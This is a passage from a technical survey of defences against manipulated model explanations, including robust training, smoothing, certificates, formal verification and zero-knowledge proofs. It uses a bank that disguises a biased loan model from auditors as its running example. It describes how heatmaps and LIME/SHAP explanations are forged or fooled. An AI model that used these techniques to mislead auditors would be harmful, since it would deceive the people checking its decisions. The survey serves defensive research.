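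This method ignores the signs of the contributions, unlike ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. Suppose a small edit to a loan application raises the loss by 5 through income and lowers it by 5 through debt. The total loss hasn't changed, so ordinary adversarial training adds no penalty, but this method adds a penalty of 10. Chen, Wu and colleagues proved that summing the signed contributions instead, with $\lambda = 1$, gives exactly ordinary adversarial training. For one-layer networks, the signed and unsigned versions are the same.

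They tested the networks with the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. In one photograph of a windflower, only 0.1 per cent of an ordinary network's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack, compared with about 60 per cent for networks trained with the penalty. They report improvements on four image datasets, with predictions about as robust as after adversarial training. But the penalty was still much larger than the classification loss when training stopped, so training had not really solved the optimisation problem. *FAR* (2020) later described this objective and ordinary adversarial training as special cases of a single framework.

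Noppel points out that the penalty, once adapted to other explanation methods, only requires an input and its altered copy to have the same explanation. Even a network that produces one fixed heatmap for every image would satisfy it perfectly.

### Flattening the model

Another way to steady a gradient is to reduce the curvature that lets it turn. For a small edit $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

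where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A smaller Hessian means that the same edit moves the explanation less. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combined three ways of shrinking it: weight decay, which keeps the weights small, softplus units in place of ReLU, and a direct penalty on the size of the Hessian. Stronger penalties gave explanations that changed less under random perturbations. For a small colour image with 3,072 values the full matrix has over 9 million entries, so the penalty has to rely on an estimate.

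Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose training with a larger learning rate. Large steps tend to push training away from weights where the loss curves sharply. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the model then also curves less with respect to its inputs. One condition is that a certain ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. On a small set of photographs, the method gave competitive accuracy with almost no extra computing, while an explicit curvature penalty was the most accurate but took about four times as long.

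The gain often fails to carry over to explanations based on attention weights, which show how much a transformer network draws on each part of its input. These weights are normalised to add up to 1. If training allows them to concentrate on one part, an attacker can move that concentration elsewhere, and larger learning rates make concentration easier. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the gain by removing the normalisation. Under their theorem, however, the most robust attention map is the uniform one, which spreads its weight equally over the whole input and so gives the user no information.

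### Protecting only the top reasons

People mostly read the first few reasons in an explanation, and the overall change in the scores is a poor guide to whether those reasons have changed. Suppose a refused applicant's scores are 0.50 for income, 0.40 for debt and 0.38 for age, and the letter lists the top two reasons. Swapping the scores for debt and age moves the explanation by a distance of only 0.03, but the letter then lists age instead of debt. Changing the original scores to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 moves the explanation by 0.46 and leaves the same two reasons in the letter.

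Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore designed a method called R2ET that protects the ranking. With the features numbered from the highest score to the lowest, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{d} \bigl(\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)\bigr) + \lambda_2\, \|H(x)\|\Bigr]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classification loss. The double sum adds up the gaps between each top-$k$ feature and each feature below the cut, and the minus sign makes training widen them. The last term is the curvature penalty. Both terms matter because, to swap two features, an edit must be at least as large as the gap between them divided by the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink. If the gap between debt and age is 0.02 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of edit, no edit smaller than 0.01 can swap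 them. Widening the gap to 0.2 raises that minimum to 0.1.

The researchers had full access to each trained model and attacked it by directly trying to change the feature ranking. The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after the attack, for plain gradients. $k$ is 8 for the first three datasets, which are tabular and have 16 to 28 features, and 50 for the rest.

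| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Curvature penalty alone | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Fast adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET, gaps alone | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
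| R2ET, both terms | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

R2ET helps most on ADHD, a dataset of brain networks with 6,555 features. On the two image datasets, the curvature penalty alone does about as well. On Bank, full R2ET is slightly worse than no defence, and on COMPAS, changing the units alone works best. The paper counts R2ET as the winner whenever any of its four variants comes first, which gives it an advantage over baselines tested in only one version. On the small tabular datasets, an explanation scrambled at random would still keep many of its top features. When the top 8 of 16 features are compared, the expected overlap is 50 per cent.

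The choice of attack mattered as much as the defence. On the ADHD data, for the undefended model, the ranking attack left 45.5 per cent of the top features in place, while an attack that maximised the total change in the scores, ignoring the ranking, left 81.1 per cent.

R2ET adds two backward passes to each training step, which takes far less computation than a full search for adversarial inputs, and accuracy hardly fell. Chen, Guo and colleagues applied three faithfulness measures and concluded that the explanations were faithful. Their claim that the protection extends to other explanation methods is too strong, because for integrated gradients on Adult, only 54.0 per cent of the top features survived with R2ET, compared with 71.8 per cent in the undefended model.

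Another risk for the bank is that R2ET has no outside reference for the right ranking, so each training step reinforces the ranking from the step before. If a model can use either sex or a proxy for it, whichever happens to rank higher early in training could stay higher. The gradient would still be correct for the finished model, but its stability would tell an auditor little.

### Training on attacks against explanations

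The most thorough re-test comes from Noppel's 2026 thesis, which compared nine training methods on Grad-CAM and the small images of CIFAR-10. Three were standard forms of adversarial training that ignore explanations, known as PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. Three were new versions of these with explanation terms. For PGD-AT, the new loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\bigr) + \lambda_e\, d\bigl(\phi_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, \phi_{\hat\theta}(x)\bigr)$$

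Here $\tilde{x}$ is an attacked copy of $x$, CE is the classification loss, and $d$ compares the new network's explanation of the attacked copy with the explanation that the original network $\hat\theta$ gave for the clean image. Comparing with the original network rules out the fixed heatmap that satisfies the earlier penalty. Another method adapted Chen, Wu and colleagues' penalty. The last two methods train on random or specially chosen perturbations, without searching for the worst case.

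In these adaptive attacks, the attacker had full access, retuned the attack for every defended network and ran 500 steps per image. Seven people looked at sample heatmaps to decide how close to the square a map had to be to count as a successful forgery.

Ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly well. When the attacker tried to draw the square without changing the prediction, all three standard methods kept the forgery rate at 0 per cent, although none had trained on attacks against explanations. The table of forgery rates shows that, apart from the TRADES version, the methods with explanation terms did well only if their training included attacks on predictions.

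| Method with an explanation term | Trained on attacks on predictions | Trained on attacks on explanations alone |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT version | 0–2% | 99–100% |
| TRADES version | 0% | 0–3% |
| MART version | 0% | 33–69% |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues' penalty, adapted | 0–1% | 98–99% |

The results in the second column are odd because the attacks succeeded even though the defender had prepared for the same kind of attack. Noppel could not find good training settings for most of these cases, so the defence may have failed because of the tuning rather than the idea. The thesis's summary leaves out these cases when it puts the forgery rate for defended networks at about zero.

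The explanation terms also made training about six times slower, with each pass through the data taking roughly 600 seconds instead of just over 90. Noppel concludes that the terms currently bring little or no benefit. Both kinds of adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 5 to 21 percentage points.

This seems to contradict the R2ET results, where adversarial training often did worse than no defence. However, Chen, Guo and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training with a limited computing budget, and they tested plain gradients. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may be easier to protect than plain gradients.

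Noppel also measured how much each defence changed the explanations of clean images, and the standard methods changed them little. The heatmaps therefore didn't collapse into a constant, but they may still be unfaithful. A retrained network may rely on different parts of the image, and a faithful heatmap would then change.

### Robust predictions without robust explanations

If ordinary adversarial training protects explanations, a lender might test only whether a model's predictions are robust and assume its explanations are too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to separate the two kinds of robustness. They added a term to adversarial training, $\lambda\,\|\phi(x+\zeta) - \phi(x)\|$, where $\phi(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$ and $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ makes explanations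 steadier under noise, and a negative one makes them less steady. They then attacked the explanations and measured how far the forged heatmap remained from the attacker's target. A larger distance counts as more robust. The table shows their results for a small network on CIFAR-10, with distances in ten-millionths.

| Extra term | Distance before the attack | Distance after the attack | Accuracy when predictions are attacked |
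|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (steadier) | 3.57 | 1.27 | 35.3% |
| Negative (less steady) | 19.00 | 7.59 | 34.9% |

The predictions are equally robust, but by this measure the explanations differ sixfold, and the network trained for steadier explanations counts as less robust. The measure is responsible for this result, because the attack worked about equally well on both networks, closing 64 per cent of the distance in the first row and 60 per cent in the second. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was there before the attack. A network whose heatmaps were all blank would get the worst possible score, although no attack could change them.

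The experiment shows that training can greatly alter explanations without affecting how well the predictions resist attack, but it is weaker evidence that one network's explanations are easier to forge than another's. The bank's earlier model, which outputs the larger of a debt score and an employment score, is a clearer example of how predictions can be stable when explanations are not. A tiny edit to the input barely changes the model's output but can switch the whole explanation from debt to employment.

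### Training for a true explanation

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) aimed directly at faithfulness. Blanking out the sky behind a camel may change a model's prediction only because real photographs have no blank skies. To avoid this, their method, DiET, alternates between two steps. It finds the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's output when random values replace everything else, then tunes the model so that erasing the rest makes no difference, while keeping its predictions close to the original model's.

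DiET was tested on images built so that the informative part was known in advance, and its explanations reportedly matched that part. The test involved no attacker. The explanations are true of the tuned model, but not necessarily of the original, which is slightly different. If a bank tuned a copy of its model to produce explanations but kept making decisions with the original, applicants would get explanations that were accurate for the copy but might not be for the model that made the decision.

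All of these training methods depend on an honest trainer. They can protect the bank from a broker who edits applications, but they don't protect a refused applicant from the bank. Heo and colleagues used the same kind of loss, with one term for predictions and another for explanations, to falsify heatmaps. Noppel raises the same doubt about the related practice of training models to match explanations drawn by people, because the model may have stopped relying on the wrong features or may just have learned to produce the approved heatmap.

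### Averaging and smoothing the explanations

An auditor who can't retrain the model can still change how the explanations are computed. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) averages the heatmaps of several methods. An attack that changes only one of four heatmaps shifts the average by a quarter as much. On 100 images, the averaged heatmap scored 0.54 on a correlation measure of the attack's success, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. On squared error, it was barely better than plain gradients.

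In the example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, the attacker targeted only one of the methods. An adaptive attacker would include the average itself in the attack's objective. The meaning of an average is also unclear. For the earlier function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 0.034 and integrated gradients give 0.993. Their average, 0.51, is neither the slope nor the feature's share of the output.

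In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) average explanation scores over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but discard extreme scores first. Their method, MeTFA, uses the fact that each sampled score has a one-half chance of falling above the median, whatever the distribution. With ten samples, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest score therefore has about a 98 per cent chance of containing the true median. MeTFA averages only the scores inside such an interval. If nine samples give income a score of 0.2 and one gives 0.9, the SmoothGrad average is 0.27 and the MeTFA average is 0.2.

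That 98 per cent describes how well the samples estimate the explainer's typical score, not whether that score is right. Gan and colleagues say that MeTFA can't fix an explainer with major faults, such as one that gives every feature the same value.

The MeTFA experiments included an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew all of MeTFA's settings. The table shows the average distance between the resulting heatmap and the attacker's target over 100 images, so a larger distance is better for the defender.

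| Explainer | No defence | MeTFA, ordinary attack | MeTFA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For class activation mapping, the adaptive attack reversed more than half of MeTFA's improvement. This attack may not have been the strongest possible, because it was optimised to forge the undefended heatmap as well as the smoothed one. An attacker who knows that the reviewer sees only the smoothed heatmap could target that one alone. The distances also don't show how close the defended heatmap came to the correct one, since a heatmap can be far from both the attacker's target and the correct heatmap.

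Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, on three other explainers and without an attack. On clean images, the difference between insertion and deletion scores got slightly worse for two explainers, for example from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE, and improved for the third. When the evaluation added noise to the images, all three improved. This fits the theory that smoothing makes an explanation more accurate about larger changes and less accurate about the exact input. These results don't show whether the heatmaps that resisted the attack were faithful.

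### More realistic queries for LIME and SHAP

Scaffolding detects the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and runs a harmless model on them, so a natural defence is to make those inputs look real. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, had SHAP draw its reference data from records similar to that of the person concerned. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Preventing deception with explanation methods using focused sampling*, trained data generators to produce inputs that resemble the training data. Both papers report that these changes made the explanations harder to manipulate.

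To see why the defence works, suppose the queries are indistinguishable from real applications. If the bank wants its biased model to decide 90 per cent of real cases, its detector has to accept 90 per cent of real applications, and so also 90 per cent of the queries. Let the biased model use only postcode and the harmless one only income, with equally large effects. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to either field, LIME's linear fit gives postcode a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. To bring postcode's weight down to income's, the bank would have to make the detector so strict that the biased model decided no more than half of the real cases, which would give up much of the discrimination.

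The argument weakens if the queries are only roughly realistic. A bank that adapts would retrain its detector on the new queries, and Slack and colleagues found that SHAP became vulnerable even when the detector was quite inaccurate.

Realistic sampling also has a cost in faithfulness, because it can credit features that the model never uses. Suppose the bank refuses everyone from a listed postcode and no one else. Half of all applicants live in one, and 80 per cent of those have low incomes, compared with 20 per cent of the others. For a refused applicant with a low income, let $v$ be the chance of refusal given what SHAP knows:

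- With nothing known, $v$ is 0.5.
- With only the low income known, $v$ is 0.8, because most people on low incomes live in a listed postcode.
- With the postcode known, $v$ is 1, whatever the income.

Income's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first, 0.3, and when it comes second, 0. Income therefore scores 0.15 and postcode gets the remaining 0.35, so income receives 30 per cent of the credit even though the model never reads it. If SHAP had drawn the missing values without regard to the known ones, income would have scored exactly zero. Drawing them to fit the known values exposes a disguised model, but it also makes an undisguised model appear to rely less on postcode than it does.

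If nearly everyone similar to the applicant lives in a listed postcode, drawing references from those similar people can shrink the score for postcode, as a one-sided reference sample does.

### Looking for signs of manipulation

An auditor can use the same weakness to detect scaffolding. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's output on each of the explainer's queries with its outputs on similar real records. If the ten real applicants closest to a query were all refused but the model approves the query, that output is anomalous. Many such anomalies suggest that the explainer's queries are going to a different model from the one used on real applicants. The auditor can then discard the suspicious queries and compute the explanation from the rest. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this method detected scaffolding and reduced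 its effect on LIME and SHAP.

Unlike retraining, this defence needs only query answers from the model's owner, though it also needs a trustworthy set of real decisions for comparison. Models that haven't been manipulated can also behave strangely on unusual inputs, so an anomaly is a reason to investigate, not proof of deceit. An owner could adapt by making the harmless model agree with the biased one near real records. That would remove the anomalies, but it would also bring the bias back into the answers to the queries that LIME weights most heavily.

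To detect attacks on images, an auditor can compare the results of different explanation methods. The images Zhang and colleagues built to manipulate one method's explanations usually distorted another's, but Heo and colleagues' manipulated networks sometimes produced misleading explanations even from methods they hadn't targeted. Methods also disagree when nothing has been manipulated, so the auditor first has to know how much disagreement is normal.

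Comparing networks may work better in some cases. In Noppel's two-step attack, a small edit to each image hides the planted trigger from Grad-CAM. On the network the edits were tuned for, the heatmap differed from the original by a mean squared error of 0.001. On other networks trained with the same trigger, the error was 0.107, close to the 0.124 for an undisguised trigger, and the trigger still changed nearly every prediction. A second network that the attacker cannot access could therefore expose the disguise. Noppel ran this to test the attack, not as a defence, and an attacker with access to both networks could try to fool both.

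Faithfulness metrics could in principle screen individual explanations too, since a square drawn over a photograph should score badly on a deletion test. But Noppel notes that researchers average these metrics over many images to reduce noise. It is an open question whether the metrics can pick out a single forged explanation, and whether an attacker could design forgeries that pass.

The table lists what each defence was tested against. An entry that begins with "would" describes an adaptive attack that the defence has to withstand, not a test that was run.

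| Defence | Attack tested | Adaptive attack | Evidence on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust attribution regularisation | Altered images that move the explanation | In Noppel's re-test, with mixed results | Stability only |
| Curvature penalty | Random noise; ranking attack in the R2ET comparison | Full access to the defended model | Mainly stability |
| R2ET | Ranking attack | Full access, aimed at the ranking | Three measures, reported as favourable |
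| Ordinary adversarial training | Attacks on predictions, Grad-CAM maps or both | Retuned for each network | Likeness to the original network's maps |
| Adversarial training with explanation terms | The same | Retuned for each network; some versions failed | Likeness to the original network's maps |
| DiET | None | None | Match with a known informative region |
| Averaging explainers | Altered images | Would target the average | Stability only |
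| MeTFA | Altered images that steer the heatmap | Tested, but perhaps not the strongest | Insertion and deletion, on other explainers and without an attack |
| Realistic queries | Scaffolding | Would retrain the detector on the new queries | Whether the known sensitive feature reappears |
| Anomaly scoring of queries | Scaffolding | Would imitate the biased model near real records | Whether the known sensitive feature reappears |
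| Second explainer | Altered images and fine-tuned networks | Would target both explainers | Disagreement between explainers only |

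## Defences with a proof or an independent check

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A certificate removes that doubt for a limited case by proving that an explanation cannot change by more than a stated amount while the input or the model stays within a stated range. Other proofs and checks address whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

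### Certificates from added noise

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify heatmaps one pixel at a time. They choose a share of the pixels to count as important, say the top 10 per cent. They make 100 copies of the image, each with random noise added, compute a heatmap for each, and count how often each pixel lands in the top 10 per cent. They certify a pixel as important if the counts show with 99.9 per cent confidence that it would land there in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies. They certify pixels as unimportant in the same way and leave the rest undecided.

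The proof works because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a pixel is in the top group with probability $p$, then after a change $\delta$ that probability is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared changes. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

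The default settings are $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which give a radius of $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10. After a change of length 0.05, a certified pixel would still be in the top group in at least 63 per cent of noisy copies, and at 0.10 in at least half. This rules out a flip from important to unimportant. However, a pixel can still fall below 75 per cent and lose its verdict, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the unchanged verdict claimed in the paper's theorem.

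A radius of 0.10 is small for a photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 0.00026, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues used noise of 8 steps per value in their experiments, which has a length of about 12, or about 120 times the radius. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which need more noise and generally leave fewer pixels certified.

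The comparison covered 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. When scores were computed directly for the input pixels, about 0 per cent of pixels were certified for gradients and integrated gradients. RISE, the random-mask method, had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. At $\tau = 0.95$ no method had any certified pixels, because even unanimous agreement among the 100 copies could not pass the test. At a true probability of 0.95, all 100 would agree by chance 0.6 per cent of the time, and the test allows an error of only 0.1 per cent.

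The certificate covers the smoothed map of important pixels but not the original scores or the prediction, so it still holds if an attacker changes the decision and leaves the heatmap alone. The method needs only the access that the explainer needs, which means someone who can only query the model could use it with RISE. However, RISE uses 6,000 masks per heatmap, so explaining 100 noisy copies of one image takes 600,000 runs of the model.

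### Bounds that also cover changes to the weights

Another kind of certificate requires no sampling. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, replace every number in the network's calculation with a range. They carry the ranges forward through the layers to the output and then backward to the gradient, which gives lower and upper limits for each feature's score.

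The one-unit network $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ has a gradient of 6 at $x = 0.2$. If an attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.1, the unit stays on and the gradient remains 6. If the attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.3, the unit may switch off, so the gradient lies between 0 and 6. The same arithmetic applies to changes in the model. If the input is fixed but each weight can change by up to 2.5 per cent, the gradient lies between 1.95 × 2.925 and 2.05 × 3.075, or 5.70 and 6.30.

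The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. The limits are always valid but may be much too wide, because the method treats quantities as varying independently. For an $x$ between 0 and 1, it would give $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the ranges to the training loss, so that the network learns weights that give narrow limits. In their experiments, only networks trained this way got useful certificates.

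With this training, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about 2 per cent for every 0.01 added to the input range. On small medical images, it fell by 5 per cent for skin conditions and 3 per cent for pneumonia. For these medical networks, the researchers could often prove that no change of up to 2.5 per cent in each weight would move the explanation into a corner of the image. They note that some model outside that range will always have a corrupted gradient. A bank that retrains its own model can go outside the range, so the proof is more useful against someone who can make only small edits to a finished model.

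The credit experiments addressed an unusual threat, in which an applicant edits a form to make the model look biased. An attack succeeded if it pushed gender into the top five features. A certificate against this would also suit a bank that wanted to keep gender out of its explanations. More reassuringly, when the researchers planted bias in the training labels, the gradients of networks trained with their method revealed it more readily than those of other networks. The researchers attribute this to their networks' nearly linear behaviour. Computing these limits requires the model's weights, and getting narrow limits usually requires control of its training.

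### The explanation with the largest certificate

A stability certificate does not show that an explanation is faithful. An explainer that returns the same scores for every input also returns them for every noisy copy, so $p = 1$ and the true radius is infinite. Only the number of samples limits the radius that an evaluator can prove.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this when they computed gradients at a network's final layer instead of for the input pixels. The resulting heatmaps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels, but they were almost constant grid patterns. The researchers then tiled four pictures of different classes into one image and checked whether the certified pixels for one class fell inside the right picture. The final-layer maps did no better than chance. They still did well on a deletion test, probably because removing pixels in a grid disrupts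 the whole image.

The bounds of Wicker and colleagues are less vulnerable to this, because they apply to the model's actual gradient. If that gradient is nearly constant, the model is close to linear. But the loan model $g + c\,(p - g)$ is exactly linear for every $c$, so its range for input changes is as narrow as possible, even when the bank has chosen $c$ to shift all the credit from sex to its proxy.

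### Proving that the stated reasons are enough

A verified sufficient explanation comes with a proof about the model's output. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it for an input $x$ and a set of features $S$. The set is sufficient if

$$\mathrm{class}\,f(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar S}) = \mathrm{class}\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

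Here the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the others take their values from $\tilde{x}$. The set is minimal if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee. The guarantee covers every input in the range, whereas the insufficiency score compares one altered input with the original.

A false reason can't pass this test. If the bank refuses applicants on postcode alone, "income" is not sufficient, because a solver would find an applicant with the same income and an unlisted postcode whom the model approves. The test also works against scaffolding if the range is wide enough. Suppose the bank uses postcode for real applicants and income for artificial ones. "Income" fails because the model approves real applicants with low incomes and unlisted postcodes, and "postcode" fails because it approves artificial applicants with high incomes and listed postcodes. The smallest sufficient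 explanation includes both, whereas LIME would report only income.

The bank still has some choice over which explanation it reports. If the model refuses applicants for either a low income or a listed postcode, then "income" and "postcode" are each a minimal, sufficient explanation for the applicant who has both. The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time, so a bank that tests postcode first will free it and report only income.

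The minimal explanation also depends on the range over which features may vary. If the model refuses everyone who earns under 30,000, and the range allows this applicant's income of 20,000 to vary by 5,000, the applicant is refused whether or not any feature stays fixed. The minimal explanation is then empty, although income alone decided the case. The image studies below all use limited ranges, so their results are about which pixels have to stay fixed to keep the decision the same when the other pixels change modestly.

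A verifier tries either to prove that no input in a given range changes the prediction or to find one that does. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a network with three inputs gives its two classes scores of 15 and 46. When two inputs are fixed and the third is allowed to vary from 0 to 1, the scores stay within 15 to 22 and 46 to 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to determine the prediction.

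*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes this kind of verification as NP-hard in general, which means that all known methods are extremely slow in the worst case. It also reports that verifiers are improving fast. Finding a minimal explanation normally takes many verification queries, up to one per feature.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike and verifying the resulting smaller network first. They build it so that any features sufficient for the smaller network are also sufficient for the original. If the result is inconclusive, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the average time for a traffic-sign image from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, or just under three hours. Anchors and SIS, two sampling methods, also search for sufficient features but don't prove that the features they find are sufficient. At most 25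 per cent of their explanations were sufficient, and on one dataset the figure was 3 per cent for Anchors and zero for SIS.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Features that can each vary alone without changing the decision may still change it together. In the bank example, the refusal stands if either income or postcode varies, but can change if both do. FAME therefore computes a joint limit on how much a group of features could shift the output. For one traffic-sign network, it found sufficient sets averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for the leading earlier method. These sets are not necessarily minimal. The paper also reports the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

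In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested their method on networks with up to 17.2 million parameters. The table gives average times per CIFAR-10 image.

| Non-linear units | Parameters | Standard explanation | Explanation with "unknown" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157,000 | 14 seconds | – |
| 24,600 | 218,000 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
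| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the larger networks also had to withstand larger changes, and the last row averages only three images. In the standard version, a feature goes into the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. After seven hours, the largest network's explanations listed 731 features on average, all included because of timeouts. De Palma and colleagues instead separate the features for which the verifier found a change of prediction from those it could not resolve. This gave 467 of the first kind and 266 of the second. The combined set of 733 features is still sufficient, but a person would struggle to use an explanation that long.

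A 17-million-parameter network is tiny compared with a modern language model, but a loan model with twenty fields may be small enough to verify quickly, especially since exact explanations are tractable for some simpler kinds of classifier. A refused applicant's main obstacle is getting access to the model's weights, which the solver needs.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, so a checker doesn't need to see the model's weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses these proofs to show that a LIME explanation came from a particular model.

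The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from its model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones. An applicant then submits a form with a random number. The bank combines the applicant's number with a secret random number it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies of the form. Neither side can steer the choice of copies, so the bank can't keep resampling until LIME produces a convenient explanation. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that covers the whole calculation.

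Fitting LIME's linear model inside the proof would be slow, so the bank only proves that its answer is nearly the best possible. Let $l(w)$ be the quantity that the fit minimises, for the reported scores $w$, and let $w^*$ be the best scores. The bank supplies a number $b$ that standard optimisation theory guarantees is no higher than $l(w^*)$. Then

$$l(w) - l(w^*) \;\le\; l(w) - b$$

and if the right-hand side is tiny, the reported scores are almost optimal, even though nobody has computed $w^*$ inside the proof.

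With 300 altered copies, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the applicant checked it in about 0.12 seconds. These figures are for credit and income models with two layers of 16 units each. Converting the weights to the format the proof software requires lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent.

This stops the bank from explaining a different model from the one that made the decision, changing models for particular applicants, or just writing "income" in every letter. An applicant can check a single letter without access to the model or the many other cases a remote audit would need, but the bank has to take part.

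A manipulated model still passes, because if the bank commits to a scaffolded model, LIME will correctly report what that model does on artificial inputs and the proof will be valid. The scheme makes the network's architecture public, so a separate component for detecting artificial inputs might attract attention, but a single network trained to behave the same way would not. Yadav and colleagues say that their method can't prevent this and that doing so would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model. They also treat the faithfulness of LIME as a separate requirement.

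### Checking the claims by running the model

An auditor who can query a model can treat an explanation of it as a set of predictions and test them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this with FAX, described in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. A language model first uses tools such as SHAP to draft an explanation of another model. FAX splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and running the explained model, with up to three tests per claim. It removes or rewrites claims that fail and doesn't present unsettled ones as fact.

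The researchers tested FAX on three models that play Crafter, a survival game. One model had learned to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, an evaluating language model read the explanation and wrote five predictions of what the game-playing model would do after specific edits to the game. The researchers then ran the game-playing model to see how many were right. Language models also rated how informative and fluent the explanations were.

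| System | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Tools and language model, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft didn't help, but running the game-playing model more than doubled the score. Fluency ratings would not have shown this, because the least accurate explanations were among the most fluent.

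Even with FAX, more than half the predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that the score of 0.46 is not the share of true claims, because the evaluator derives different tests from each explanation, and simple claims lead to easier tests. FAX also checks its claims with the same editing tool that the benchmark uses for scoring, so some of its advantage may come from keeping claims about the kind of edit used in the benchmark. On ordinary tabular datasets, FAX performed about as well as earlier systems, but the researchers found that a language model can score well there by relying on its knowledge of the subject, without knowing how the model being explained works.

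A single edit can also mislead. For the applicant with two independent grounds for refusal, raising the income would leave the refusal in place, so the test would count against "low income" even though it was one of the grounds. The approach doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs permission to submit edited inputs and a model that handles them as it handles real ones, which a scaffolded model would not do.

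### Language models with the explanation built in

Instead of checking an explanation afterwards, a developer can make it part of the calculation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They inserted a layer of named concepts just before the step that scores each possible next word. In simplified form, the model's internal state is

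$$h = \sum_k a_k v_k + u$$

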